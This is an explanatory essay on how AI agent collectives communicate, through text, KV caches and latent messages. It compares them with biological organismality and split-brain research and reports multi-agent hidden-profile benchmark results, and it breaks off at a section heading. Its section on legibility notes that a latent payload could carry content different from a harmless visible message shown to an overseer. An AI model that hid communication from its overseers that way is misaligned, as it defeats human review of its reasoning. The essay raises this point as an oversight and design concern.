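# Communication bandwidth and shared state in collectives of AI agents

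## What are an agent collective, a communication channel and organismality?

An AI agent is one running instance of a language model, with its own instructions, its own working text (its context) and usually some tools, such as a web browser or a terminal for running programs. A collective is several agents whose actions depend on one another. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of how such agents communicate, describes the usual arrangement, in which a planner proposes a strategy, a critic replies and a coder edits the plan, all in ordinary written language.

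A communication channel is any route by which one agent's state can affect another's. Channels differ in bandwidth, which is how much they can carry per step, and in coupling, which is how strongly and directly one agent's state affects another's. In the early years, nearly every channel carried text, but engineers have since built channels that pass one model's internal numbers directly into another. These channels raise the questions of whether a tightly coupled collective starts to resemble a single organism and whether people can still follow its reasoning.

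### From a sentence to hidden states and back

Suppose an agent that tests software has the words "The login test failed" in its context. A language model computes with numbers, so the text has to be converted into numbers. A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This text might become four tokens, one per word. The model then looks up each token in a table to get its embedding, a list of numbers (often several thousand) that is the same wherever the token occurs.

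The embeddings then go through a stack of layers. Qwen3-4B, a small model whose weights anyone can download, has 36. In each layer an attention step lets a token draw on the tokens before it, and a feed-forward step then works on each token by itself. The layer adds both results to what was already there, or, in the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024):

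$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

Here the hidden state $h_i^l$ is the list of numbers for token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is the contribution of attention, and $f_i^l$ is that of the feed-forward step. The hidden state of "failed" initially represents only the word itself, but after some layers it can also reflect that a login test failed.

Attention works by comparison. As *MultiAlloc* (2026), a paper on compressing model memory, sets out, the model multiplies each hidden state by three learned matrices and so gets a query, a key and a value:

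$$q = W^Q h, \quad k = W^K h, \quad v = W^V h$$

The layer multiplies the query of "failed" by the keys of "The", "login", "test" and "failed" itself, which gives one score per token. It turns the scores into weights and adds up the four tokens' values in proportion to these weights. If "login" gets a high score, much of its value ends up in the new hidden state of "failed".

A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the key and value of "login" stay the same however the text continues. The model therefore stores them instead of recomputing them. This store, which has an entry for each token in each layer, is called the KV cache. The model fills it for the whole prompt in one parallel pass, called prefill.

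To write the next token, the model converts the final hidden state of "failed" into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws one of them. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes this step in detail. If "because" has a probability of 50 per cent and "again" 30 per cent, the model might draw "because". It then appends the word, runs it through all the layers, adds its keys and values to the cache and draws the next token. The model writes everything by repeating this loop, called decoding, which produces one token per turn.

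Drawing a token discards information about the probabilities behind it. A reader who sees "because" cannot tell whether its probability was 50 or 99 per cent, or that "again" was the second most likely token. According to Liu, one token carries at most about 15 to 17 bits, while a hidden state of 4,096 or more numbers has room for over 40,000. This comparison somewhat overstates the hidden state's advantage, since it may hold less information than it has room for and most messages are longer than one token.

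The size of a cache is an even more misleading measure of the information it carries. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) reports a cache of about 557 megabytes for some 3,800 tokens in Qwen3-4B. At that rate, the four words about the login test take up more than half a megabyte. But at 17 bits per token, all 3,800 tokens fit into about 8 kilobytes, and a second copy of the same model could rebuild the entire cache from them, because the model computes the cache from the tokens by fixed arithmetic. An agent that receives the cache saves that computation and gains access to whatever the sender had read but would have left out of a written message.

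### Messages, stores and latent links

The testing agent might work with a second agent that repairs code, and can send it a written message such as "The login test failed because the password field was empty." The repairing agent runs those tokens through its own layers and builds its own hidden states from them. The sender has to decode the message token by token, and the receiver then has to prefill it. People who want to replace text usually complain about this overhead.

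The testing agent can also put the same line into a shared store, such as a file that every agent in the collective can open. An agent that starts work the next day will still find it there, even if the testing agent has shut down.

In a latent message, the testing agent sends embeddings, hidden states or its KV cache instead of text. The repairing agent can then attend to the whole test log as though the log had been in its own prompt. This is simplest when both agents run the same model; otherwise something has to convert one model's internal representations into a form the other can use.

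### Organismality and its two axes

Biologists have long asked when many things count as one. They traditionally defined an organism by a list of traits, such as growing, responding to stimuli and keeping its internal conditions steady. In *Beyond society*, David Queller and Joan Strassmann (2009) argued that every organism evolved from groups of simpler units, and proposed defining an organism by high cooperation and almost no conflict among its parts. Organismality is the degree to which a unit fits that definition. The fit need not be perfect. Even an ordinary animal carries a few genes that are passed to more than their share of its offspring at the expense of its other genes.

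Cooperation and conflict have separate axes. In *What is the meaning of 'one'?* (2009), a Rice University press release, Strassmann explained that the opposite of high cooperation is the absence of cooperation, and that a group can lack cooperation without any fighting. The two axes form four regions, in which she and her collaborator have placed dozens of biological examples.

| | Less conflict | More conflict |
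|---|---|---|
| **More cooperation** | Organisms: a mouse, a honeybee colony | Societies: a human city |
| **Less cooperation** | Simple groups: a clone of aphids | Competitors: a lion and a gazelle |

Queller and Strassmann place the honeybee colony beside the mouse, even though the bees fly about separately. They find that a city, despite needing a great deal of cooperation, has far too much conflict to count as an organism. The aphids in a clone are genetically identical and have little conflict, but they also do little for one another.

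An organism can develop from either a society or a simple group. Queller and Strassmann's lecture slides, *What is an organism?*, trace honeybee colonies to societies that reduced their conflicts, and colonies of social aphids to simple groups that added cooperation. A better communication channel might well add cooperation among AI agents, but if it doesn't also reduce their conflicts, the result is a society rather than a single organism.

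*Beyond society* also lists traits that people tend to expect of an organism and that its definition does without. The slides supply most of the counterexamples:

- physical contiguity (the bees of a colony are not attached to each other);
- indivisibility (a honeybee colony can split);
- clonality or high relatedness (a pair of anglerfish mates can qualify);
- development from a single cell (the slime mould *Dictyostelium* forms when separate cells crawl together);
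- passing on the genes of all parts together, in the short or the long term (the bobtail squid does not inherit the glowing bacteria it lives with);
- an early split between cells that reproduce and cells that only build the body;
- membership in one species (the mitochondria that power animal cells descend from bacteria).

This list doesn't exclude agents that run on separate servers or on different models. A later amendment is harder to apply to AI agents. In *Problems of multi-species organisms*, Queller and Strassmann (2016) consider ants that another species captures as pupae and that grow up to work, mostly in harmony, in their captors' colony. They don't count this as organismal, because they require each party to have *evolved* to benefit its partners, not just to behave cooperatively. AI agents have not evolved in that sense, since developers trained them and users give them their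 instructions. Only the behavioural part of the definition applies to them, which is how much the agents actually help one another and how much they obstruct or harm one another.

That part carries over fairly well, because the two biologists insist on actual behaviour. In the slides, they use relatedness and mutual dependence to explain why parts cooperate, but keep both out of the definition. Similarly, identical weights may make it easier for copies of one model to cooperate, but sharing weights is not itself cooperation, just as sharing genes is not in the aphid clone.

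A group's place on the chart can also change. Díaz-Muñoz, Boddy and colleagues (2016), in *Contextual organismality*, give the honeybee as an example. When a colony reproduces, rival queens fight to the death, and the colony settles into its well-known harmony only once a single queen is left. If agents are similar, finding them cooperative on one task at one stage of the work is evidence only about that task and stage.

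### Four things that are easy to confuse

Bandwidth, integration, cooperation and task performance are distinct, and each can be high while another is low. A group with a wide channel may not be close-knit, and a close-knit group may not be capable.

Integration is the degree to which the behaviour of the whole depends jointly on its members' states, so that it cannot be predicted from each member alone. If an agent sends 557 megabytes of cache to another agent, which then does exactly what it would have done anyway, bandwidth is high but integration is zero. Liu warns that a large cache may even harm the receiver's performance if the two models' layers or positions do not line up. Integration can also be high when bandwidth is very low. Suppose two agents each toss a coin, one sends its result to the other as a single bit, and the other releases a payment only if the coins differ. The payment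 depends on both coins, and knowing just one of them does not help predict whether it will go out.

Cooperation concerns what the interaction does for the parties. Queller and Strassmann give the example of the malaria parasite and its host, whose bodies affect each other in countless ways while each is adapted to thwart the other. The pair is integrated in the sense of joint dependence, though Queller and Strassmann reserve that word for parts that work towards a common function. Two agents that bid against each other in an auction are in a similar position. By contrast, suppose twenty agents divide up the chapters of a book through a shared list and then translate them without communicating further. Cooperation is high, because all of them contribute to the same book and none gets in the way. Integration is low, because after the initial division of labour each chapter depends only on the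 agent that translated it.

Performance is how well the collective does its assigned job, which is different from how well its agents cooperate. Suppose the login test failed only because the network was down. The testing agent reports a fault in the code, the repairing agent rewrites the code, and a third agent checks the rewrite against the report and approves it. The agents have cooperated smoothly but broken a working login page. A collective can also perform well without cooperation. If ten agents compete to write the fastest program and share no techniques, the best entry may still be excellent, and only that entry counts.

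A higher benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a collective has become more like an organism, and the amount of data its members exchange is even weaker evidence. To test for integration, an experimenter has to change one agent's state, or cut the channel, and see whether the other agents' behavior changes. Identifying cooperation and conflict requires examining which agents helped or hindered which others.

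### Why legibility is a separate question

Legibility is how well people can read the record of a collective's reasoning and learn from it why the collective acted. None of the four quantities determines legibility, because it concerns someone outside the channel. If the testing agent passes its cache to the repairing agent, which then fixes the login page on the first attempt, the channel has worked well for both agents. But an engineer who opens the log afterwards finds several hundred megabytes of numbers, from which it is hard to learn why the agents acted as they did.

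Liu sees real advantages in latent messages but concedes that people can read a written message at once, which they rely on for debugging and safety review, whereas they need extra tools to interpret a latent one. A written message may still be incomplete or wrong about why the agent acted, since it contains only what the agent wrote. Where people need to audit the exchange, Liu suggests sending both a short visible text for the overseer and a latent payload for the detail. The designers would have to tie the two together, both cryptographically and in meaning. Otherwise, the overseer could be reading a harmless sentence while the latent payload carried something else.

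## In living things, does closer communication turn many into one?

Separate living things have joined into larger units many times. Bacteria became parts of larger cells, cells formed bodies, and insects formed colonies. Biologists disagree about how much communication contributed. Some hold that direct enough communication removes the boundary between units and that this connection itself produces cooperation. Others hold that units merge when their interests coincide, and that communication only helps them act on interests they already share.

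### Cells joined by gap junctions

In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (2019), the biologist Michael Levin argued that communication can turn many cells into one self. His main example is the gap junction, a protein channel that directly connects the insides of two neighbouring cells. Ions and small molecules pass through it, and cells can open or close it.

Most signals between cells take a different route. One cell secretes a chemical, which drifts to another cell and binds to a receptor on its surface. The signal comes from outside, so the receiving cell can respond to it or ignore it. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), Levin explains what changes when the signal goes through a gap junction:

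1. Something damages cell A, and the calcium level inside it spikes.
2. The calcium spike spreads through the gap junction into cell B.
3. Cell B reacts as it would to a calcium spike of its own. Calcium has no mark of origin, so nothing in cell B distinguishes A's signal from one that started in B.
4. For cell B, the effects amount to a false memory, because nothing damaged it. For the two cells taken together, the memory is true.
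5. As many such signals mix across a tissue, the cells' separate histories blur, and the tissue begins to respond as a unit to events in any part of it.

Levin later called this the "owner wiping property" of gap junctions, in *Bioelectric networks* (2023). The resulting memory belongs to the network. *Self-Improvising Memory* gives the more familiar example of a rat that has learned to press a lever for food. Its paw skin cells touched the lever and its gut cells received the food, but no single cell experienced both, so only the rat as a whole has the association.

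Levin also argues that coupled cells cannot cheat each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, a standard model of cooperation, each of two players does better by betraying the other, or "defecting", although both do better if neither defects than if both do. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* says that gap junctions change the game because whatever a cell does to its neighbour immediately affects the cell itself. Levin therefore proposes letting players merge and split as well as cooperate and defect. Merged players cannot defect against each other.

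This second claim is about consequences, whereas the numbered steps are about information. Gap junctions happen to transmit both, since the ions that signal a disturbance are also part of it. A telephone line can carry news of an injury without spreading the injury, so Levin's argument about cheating may not apply to it.

Levin concludes from both claims that cells in a body are exactly as selfish as free-living ones, but that the self they look after has grown. He defines a self as the set of parts that work towards the same goal, and measures its size by the distance, in space and time, over which it can detect events and try to influence them. A solitary cell might react to abnormal acidity around it. When surgeons transplant a salamander limb to a new position, its cells change the number of fingers they build to suit that position, which no cell could do on local information alone.

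Most of the evidence comes from cancer. Cancer-causing genes and chemicals close gap junctions, and the cut-off cells then multiply and migrate as though the rest of the body were their surroundings. Plastic barriers between cells induce tumours, but the same plastic in powdered form does not. When experimenters changed the voltage across the membranes of one group of cells in tadpoles with normal genes, ordinary pigment cells began to spread like a melanoma. Shifting the voltage in the opposite direction prevented tumours that human cancer genes would normally have caused, even though those genes were still strongly active.

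These experiments count against the view that shared genes are enough to keep cells cooperating. All the cells of a tadpole descend from one egg, and nobody altered the genes of those pigment cells, yet they stopped cooperating. The experiments are weaker support for the rest of Levin's argument. Voltage affects many things in a cell besides its gap junctions, so the results don't single out the loss of ownership marks as the cause. The experiments also used an animal that had already evolved as a single organism, so they don't show that communication between cells first produced such organisms, even if it may be needed to keep them working.

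To test this, Levin has proposed forcing an organism that normally lives as single cells to make gap junctions and the proteins that control voltage. He predicts that it should form something like an animal body. That would be much stronger evidence than a tumour, because the cells would have been connected before they began to cooperate.

On Levin's account, sharing has to be selective, through junctions that can close. Parts that share too little never bind into a larger self, while parts that share too much become what he calls a "homogenous soup", in which no part differs enough from the others to do a specialised job. A body contains selves within selves, and each inner one persists only as far as it restricts what flows in from its neighbours.

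### Information in the major transitions

In *The major evolutionary transitions* (1995), John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described a series of steps by which life became more complex, and argued that these steps involved changes in how living things store and transmit information. In these steps, separate genes joined into chromosomes, single cells gave rise to animals and plants, solitary animals formed colonies, and primate societies became human societies with language.

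When many become one in living things, the reason is often shared inheritance more than communication. A cell copies the genes on a chromosome together, so a gene that ruins its neighbours' chances of being passed on also ruins its own. This binds the genes together even though they don't exchange messages about what to do next.

The order in which cooperation and communication develop also matters. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) describes a transition from many individuals to one that starts with units interacting in clusters. Selection favours cooperation where a unit's success depends on that of its cluster, and new ways of passing information may then emerge to coordinate the group. These let the group control itself more efficiently, and in time it becomes an individual. In this sequence, communication strengthens a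 group whose members already have some reason to cooperate.

Language is the most useful case for separating closer communication from the merging of many individuals into one. It carries far more information than any earlier signal between animals, and Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues credit it with letting human groups adapt faster than natural selection could change them. But they also observe that it has not produced discrete superorganisms. People belong to several overlapping groups at once and move freely between them. They still live in societies, which use norms and institutions to manage the conflicts that remain.

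### Colonies that run on narrow signals

Ants and honeybees cooperate to a high degree with much less. An ant that finds food lays a scent (pheromone) trail on its way home. Other ants follow the trail and add to it if they also find food, while trails to exhausted sources evaporate. A honeybee returning from good flowers performs a waggle dance on the comb. The angle of the dance indicates the direction of the flowers relative to the sun, and its duration their distance. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues note that trails and dances let a whole colony use what individual insects have found to make sound decisions about where to forage.

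A waggle dance carries less information than the 15 to 17 bits that a single token can carry. Even if a watching bee could distinguish 32 directions and 32 distances, which is a generous assumption, one dance would carry only ten bits, five for direction and five for distance.

Some coordination needs no signal addressed to anyone. In 1959 the French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the word stigmergy to describe how termites' building is guided by what they have already built. When a termite drops a pellet of mud, other termites become more likely to drop theirs nearby, and a pillar rises without any termite having planned it. Ants' scent trails work similarly. In both cases, the trace stays in the environment, and whichever insect comes past next responds to it.

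Colonies show that high levels of cooperation don't require wide channels or direct access to members' internal states. A bee that follows another's dance gets information through its senses and remains a separate animal. But colonies are poor evidence that communication is unimportant, because they use many signals at once and a small signal can have a large effect, as when one dance sends dozens of bees to the same field. Levin would not object to calling the colony a self, since he extends his account to swarms and mentions termites that repair their nest much as a body heals. If a colony is a self, though, then erasing the marks that show whose information is whose is only one way of binding parts together.

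In bacteria, similar communication channels can have opposite effects. Many species use quorum sensing, in which each cell releases a signal molecule and responds to its concentration, which rises as the population gets denser. Díaz-Muñoz and colleagues report that *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* responds to crowding by forming a biofilm, a fixed community in which cells live close to their kin and cooperate more. In the genus *Vibrio*, crowding suppresses biofilms. They explain the difference by what each kind of bacterium gains. Some do better by building up a biofilm and outcompeting their neighbours for nutrients, others by dispersing to avoid competing with their own kind. Predicting whether the cells will gather or disperse therefore requires knowing what they gain, not just how the signal works.

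### Relatedness, policing and shared fate

Those gains are the centre of the rival explanation. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, uses inclusive fitness, which counts an animal's own offspring together with its effect on the reproduction of relatives, weighted by how closely related they are. Two parties are in conflict when different outcomes would maximise their inclusive fitness. According to Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping to raise siblings instead of having offspring when

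$$b \, r_{\text{sib}} > c \, r_{\text{off}}$$

Here $b$ is the number of extra siblings the helper raises, $c$ is the number of its own offspring it gives up, and the two $r$ terms are its relatedness to siblings and to offspring.

In a clone of cells, both $r$ terms equal 1 and cancel out, so selection favors helping whenever $b$ is greater than $c$. In an ant or bee colony whose queen mated only once, a worker is related by 0.75 to her sisters and by 0.25 to her brothers, which averages 0.5, the same as her relatedness to her own offspring. The terms cancel out again, so selection favors raising siblings even if it is only slightly more efficient than raising offspring.

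Barring mutations, the cells of a clone have the same interests on every question, but members of a family can have different ones. A worker bee can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into males, and she is related by 0.5 to her own sons but only by 0.25 to the queen's. The queen is also more closely related to her own sons than to a worker's, so their interests conflict. More signalling between the bees does not change how closely they are related.

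Colonies often settle this dispute by worker policing, in which workers prevent one another from reproducing. If the queen has mated with many males, most workers are half-sisters, and a worker is related by only about 0.125 to a half-sister's son but by 0.25 to a son of the queen. Each worker therefore benefits genetically when the colony raises the queen's sons instead of her half-sisters' sons, so she gains from stopping other workers from laying eggs, even though she would also gain from laying her own. Where policing is effective, the colony has little open conflict.

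In another of Bourke's examples, ignorance prevents open conflict. When a queen has mated with several males, workers would do better by raising their full sisters as the next queens and neglecting their half-sisters. This conflict of interest remains only potential because workers cannot effectively tell the two kinds of sister apart, which Bourke calls an informational constraint. If better communication let workers sort one another by father, the colony could split into competing families.

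More information might equally reduce conflict, for instance by helping workers find eggs that the queen did not lay. The effect depends on what the bees learn and what they could gain from it.

Bourke's article is partly a reply to the biologist Jacobus Boomsma, who thinks that conflict played almost no part at the origin of the major transitions because the founders committed to each other for life, which made the two relatedness terms equal from the beginning. Bourke accepts this for multicellular bodies but not for insect colonies, where a daughter might mate and replace her mother as queen. Both use kinship to explain how much conflict there was to overcome.

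Kinship can't explain partnerships between species, so Queller and Strassmann turn to shared fate. The bacterium *Buchnera* lives inside aphids, supplies them with essential amino acids and passes to the next generation through the aphid's eggs. If the aphid fails to reproduce, so do its bacteria. By contrast, the crustacean *Cymothoa exigua* destroys a fish's tongue and attaches itself to the stump, where some biologists have suggested that it serves as a replacement. Despite this close attachment, it doesn't reproduce with the fish and may lose its host as the fish grows. Infected fish suffer from anaemia, tissue damage and stunted growth. Queller and Strassmann class the aphid and its bacteria as an organism, and the fish and the crustacean as a host and a parasite.

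They also list rules that limit conflict inside accepted organisms. In a fair meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, each of the two copies of a gene has the same chance of being passed on, so neither can gain by harming the other. Most animals begin as a single cell, so all their cells start out genetically alike. Mitochondria usually come from only one parent, which keeps two lineages from competing within the same cell. None of these rules works by increasing communication between the parts.

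Levin and the evolutionary biologists are partly answering different questions. Levin describes how cells come to act together within one lifetime, while the biologists explain why selection let such arrangements last. He calls his definition of an individual independent of genetic and evolutionary ones. Both accounts can be right about the cells of a tadpole, which share an origin and a fate as well as a network of gap junctions. They disagree about units that are closely connected but have different interests, and the example of the fish and its parasite is evidence against the idea that close connection is enough to make many into one.

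### How much connection does a unified mind need?

Unity of mind is a separate question from organismality. It concerns integration, meaning whether what one part of the brain takes in becomes available to the rest for speech, movement and judgement. Surgeons have inadvertently created a test of integration by sometimes cutting the corpus callosum, the thick band of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain, to control severe epilepsy. *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025), a University of California news article, gives the number of fibres as about 250 million, while *The Corpus Callosum and the Visual Cortex* cites an older estimate of 170 to 190 million.

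After a complete cut, the halves often fail to share what they perceive. Each half sees the opposite side of the visual field and controls the opposite hand, and in most people only the left half can speak. If an experimenter flashes the word "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right, the patient reports seeing only "dog". One such patient drew a fire when answering with the left hand. Patients don't combine the two words into a hot dog, because neither half saw both.

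Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, compared three patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut with one, BT, whose surgeon had left about a centimetre intact at the back. According to textbook anatomy, that region serves vision, so the researchers expected BT to combine information from the two sides in visual tasks, but not in tasks involving touch or language.

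The researchers asked patients to name objects held out of sight in one hand, say how many fingers the experimenter was showing at the edge of their vision, and point to the place on one hand that matched a touch on the other. Patients also copied patterns with coloured blocks and made hand gestures on spoken instruction. Each test had a version that one half of the brain could complete alone and a version that required both. The researchers counted a patient as disconnected if the patient passed the first version and performed at chance on the second. Where chance was hard to define, they compared the two hands directly. The three patients with complete cuts showed disconnection, but BT showed none on any test.

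Brain scans fit this result. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (Santander, Bekir and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025) measured functional connectivity, which is how closely activity in different regions rises and falls together. Complete cuts severely disrupted connectivity between the two halves, but it remained widespread in patients with partial cuts, even with only a centimetre left.

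The finding depends heavily on one man, BT. He was first tested almost six years after his operation, while the other three patients in Bekir and colleagues' study had had between 6 and 34 months to recover. The team suspects that his brain rerouted signals through the remaining fibres, and Fernandez reports signs of unusual routes from front to back. A human callosum is roughly seven centimetres long, so even the centimetre BT kept may well contain tens of millions of fibres. His case shows that most of the callosum can be dispensable, but it doesn't show how little would be enough, which the researchers list as an open question.

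Even a complete cut leaves some connections, because smaller bridges and deeper structures still link the two halves of the brain. *Interhemispheric functional connectivity* (Marcantoni, Piccolantonio and colleagues, 2024) reports that some brain networks remained two-sided after a complete cut, which suggests that signals took deeper routes. A conference abstract in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Schedule of Events* (2025) reports simulated cuts in which those routes could not sustain widespread integration. Together, these results look more like a threshold than a steady rise, with a large change between a very small connection and a modest one and little measurable benefit beyond that.

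The brain also provides some evidence that signals can be combined into a unified whole while still carrying information about where they came from. *Parallel Wires*, a study of the visual fibres in the callosum of humans and mice, found that signals from the left and right visual fields travel in separate streams, which preserves their spatial origin. People with an intact callosum nevertheless see one visual scene.

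Twins joined at the head raise the opposite question, whether connecting two brains makes one mind. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, born in Canada in 2006, have a bridge of tissue between their thalami, the structures that relay most sensory signals to the cortex. In a 2011 profile in *The New York Times Magazine*, Susan Dominus described a test in which a light flashed into one girl's eyes produced a response in the brain of the other, whose eyes were covered. She also reported that Krista liked ketchup and Tatiana did not, which the family discovered when Tatiana tried to scrape it off her tongue while only Krista was eating it. These accounts are weak evidence because they rely mostly on family testimony and informal testing. If they are accurate, the girls share some sensations but differ in whether they like them.

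In these cases, how closely the parts communicate is a poor guide to whether they form one organism. A split-brain patient has lost much of the integration between the two halves of the brain, but is as much one organism as before by Queller and Strassmann's standard. The halves still depend on one heart and descend from one fertilised egg, and neither can reproduce at the other's expense. The twins gained some integration through their neural bridge but remained two people with different tastes, so a wider connection can unify perception without giving the parts the same preferences.

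### Parts that become simpler

After a transition, whatever its cause, the parts often become less capable on their own. Mitochondria and chloroplasts, once free-living bacteria, now depend on genes in the cell nucleus. Cells in tissues and organs cannot survive alone. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues add that the specialised castes of social insects have smaller brains, and that in social mammals brain size tends to decline as group members become more closely related and divide up more of their work.

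Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues suggest two reasons why the parts of a collective become simpler. General ability is wasted on a part that does only one job, and it endangers the whole because a clever part can find new ways to pursue its own interests. The standard examples of this danger are cancer cells and worker insects that lay their own eggs, both of which have driven the evolution of resource-intensive policing. The researchers expect this control to have a drawback, since a collective of simplified parts may produce fewer new ideas. They treat human culture as an exception because it coordinates people without reducing them to single functions.

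Levin, by contrast, stresses that cells remain competent problem-solvers inside a body. In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"*, he predicts that adaptive robots will need components with goals of their own. Such components would sometimes defect, as cells do in cancer, and he thinks that "robot cancer" and really adaptable robots are both absent today for the same reason. Both accounts involve a trade-off between capable parts and obedient ones, but they differ on how obedient the parts of a successful whole will become.

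### What would a wider channel change?

Suppose an experimenter widens the channel between some units and holds everything else fixed, including their interests, abilities and the rules that govern them.

In Levin's account, the effect of closer communication depends on the kind of channel. If the channel connects the units' internal states directly, and signals carry no mark of where they came from, the units' separate identities should blur, conflict between them should fall, and the group should begin to pursue larger goals than any unit could alone. Past some point, widening the channel further should make the units too similar to be useful. Widening an ordinary channel, where the receiver can identify the sender and ignore the message, should bind the units much less.

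In the view of Bourke and of Queller and Strassmann, the underlying conflicts should not change, because the experimenter has not changed their causes. Units with the same interests should coordinate better, while those with different interests might police each other more effectively or discover which others they could benefit from exploiting. Which of these happens should depend more on the content of the new information than on its quantity.

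The split-brain results bear only on integration and give no reason to expect less conflict. They suggest that integration increases greatly when a channel widens from almost nothing to a modest width, perhaps after a long period of adjustment, and changes little after that. A short experiment should not show the parts becoming simpler either, since in nature that took many generations of selection.

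The clearest test would therefore use units with different interests and a channel that connects the inside of one directly to the inside of another. Levin's argument predicts that the units will start to merge, while the evolutionary account predicts a relationship more like that between a fish and the parasite that replaces its tongue. For a fair test, the experimenter would have to check whether a unit that harms another is also harmed through the channel. If it is, the units share a fate as well as a wider channel, and both accounts predict more cooperation.

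## How far can written messages join agents together?

Most AI agents communicate in ordinary written language. *Beyond Self-Talk* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agent communication, describes two earlier approaches. Early designers gave agents small formal languages with fixed message types such as "inform", "request" and "propose", which failed on subjects the designers had not planned for. Later systems learned their own message formats, but each format suited one narrow task and was hard for people to interpret. Language models made both approaches unnecessary because they can already discuss almost anything.

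An agent that reads a message, like a bee that watches a waggle dance, takes in a signal from outside, and its internal state stays separate from the sender's.

### What a message leaves out

Suppose the testing agent suspects that an empty password field broke the login page, but considers a network fault almost as likely. It writes only, "The login test failed because the password field was empty." Even if both agents run the same model, the repairing agent's hidden states for this sentence differ from the sender's, because each agent has different text before it in its context.

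The message left out the network fault, so the repairing agent now reads a guess as a finding. Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to text in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, arguing that a written message typically exposes a single line of thought and that many of its words only keep the sentence fluent. Zhang and Emu (2026) likewise point out in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* that the reader never sees the alternatives the model represented while writing.

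But the testing agent could have added "or possibly because the network was down". It could also have forwarded its entire context, from which a second copy of the same model could rebuild the sender's cache. Text loses so much in practice because agents send short summaries, and whether the loss matters depends on what they leave out.

Text also has advantages. A model from one company can read a message from another company's model without a converter. Programs can store the message, search it and quote it word for word. The system can also attach the author's name, so a reader can ask the author a question or decide not to believe the message. A signal that passes between cells through a gap junction has no such label, and Levin thinks this is why it merges them. If he is right, signed messages should coordinate agents without merging them.

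### Do agents pool what each of them knows?

The hidden profile is a standard psychological test of whether a group pools its knowledge. Everyone in the group knows some of the same facts, which favour a wrong answer. Each member also knows facts that nobody else does, and combining these reveals the right answer.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, turned this into HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks for AI agents. In one of them, four agents choose among three places of refuge. All four know that West City has hotels ready, that East Town offers shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also has one fact of its own:

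- the river is just below the bridge to West City;
- a dam upstream is about to release water;
- a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town;
- a massive fire is blocking that truck.

The first two facts rule out the bridge and the other two rule out the tunnel, which leaves the driveway up to North Hill. Nobody tells the agents that they have different facts.

Li and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, with ten sessions per task. After discussion, the agents were right 30.1 per cent of the time, compared with 80.7 per cent for a single agent with all the facts. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67.1 per cent in discussion, 31 points below its own score with all the facts, while discussion did not improve GPT-5-Nano's accuracy at all. Models that reasoned well on their own did not reliably do well in a group.

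Longer discussion did not solve the problem. On three tasks, GPT-4.1 agents scored highest with 15 rounds of discussion (23.3 per cent) and did worse with 20 (13.3 per cent). Telling them that their information might differ raised the score to 36.7 per cent, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7 per cent. Larger groups mostly gained less from discussion. It added about 35 points in groups of three and less than one point in groups of seven, although Li and colleagues used only five tasks for each of the larger sizes.

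They then changed the procedure on 18 tasks, with a much larger effect:

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Each agent shares one or two facts and a doubt, then all weigh the evidence and vote | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Each agent's first message contains everything it knows | 92.6% | 98.2% |

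The last row matters most for the question of bandwidth. The agents communicated in text throughout, and once the facts were written down, they reasoned from them almost perfectly. Before that, they had lacked a few sentences that any of them could have written at any time. Sharing a KV cache of an agent's whole prompt would have disclosed its private fact automatically, but so would sharing a written copy of the prompt. If a latent channel does better than ordinary discussion on a task like this, the reason may be that agents no longer choose what to share.

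Steering the conversation helps too. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) adds a controller that chooses, before each turn, which agent speaks and whether it should challenge the group's favoured answer, explain a disagreement or offer new evidence. Across 12 models, agents that spoke in a fixed order averaged 26 per cent on HiddenBench, while those under the best controller, which used a few fixed rules, averaged 83 per cent. Accuracy fell most when the controller could no longer ask an agent that had said little to share its facts.

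The size of this gain is uncertain. The steered scores are all multiples of one forty-fifth, which suggests that they come from 45 tasks, whereas the fixed-order scores cover all 65. The system also tries every intervention at each turn before choosing one, so it uses far more computation than a plain discussion. But the underlying weakness seems to persist in newer models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from 2026, scored 43 per cent when its agents spoke in a fixed order and 95 per cent when each agent had all the facts.

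People also do badly at hidden profiles, though less badly than models. Li and colleagues gave three tasks to groups of people, who were right 12.5 per cent of the time before discussion, 38.5 per cent after it and 60.4 per cent when given all the facts. Discussion therefore closed a little over half of the gap between the first and last figures, compared with about a third for GPT-4.1. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) suggests one reason for the difference. It compares groups of people with groups of models on the Wason task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to check a rule. When only one member of a human group had picked a certain card, that choice almost always came up early in the discussion. In groups of models it often never came up, apparently because the majority had already settled on an answer.

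### Is a team better than one agent?

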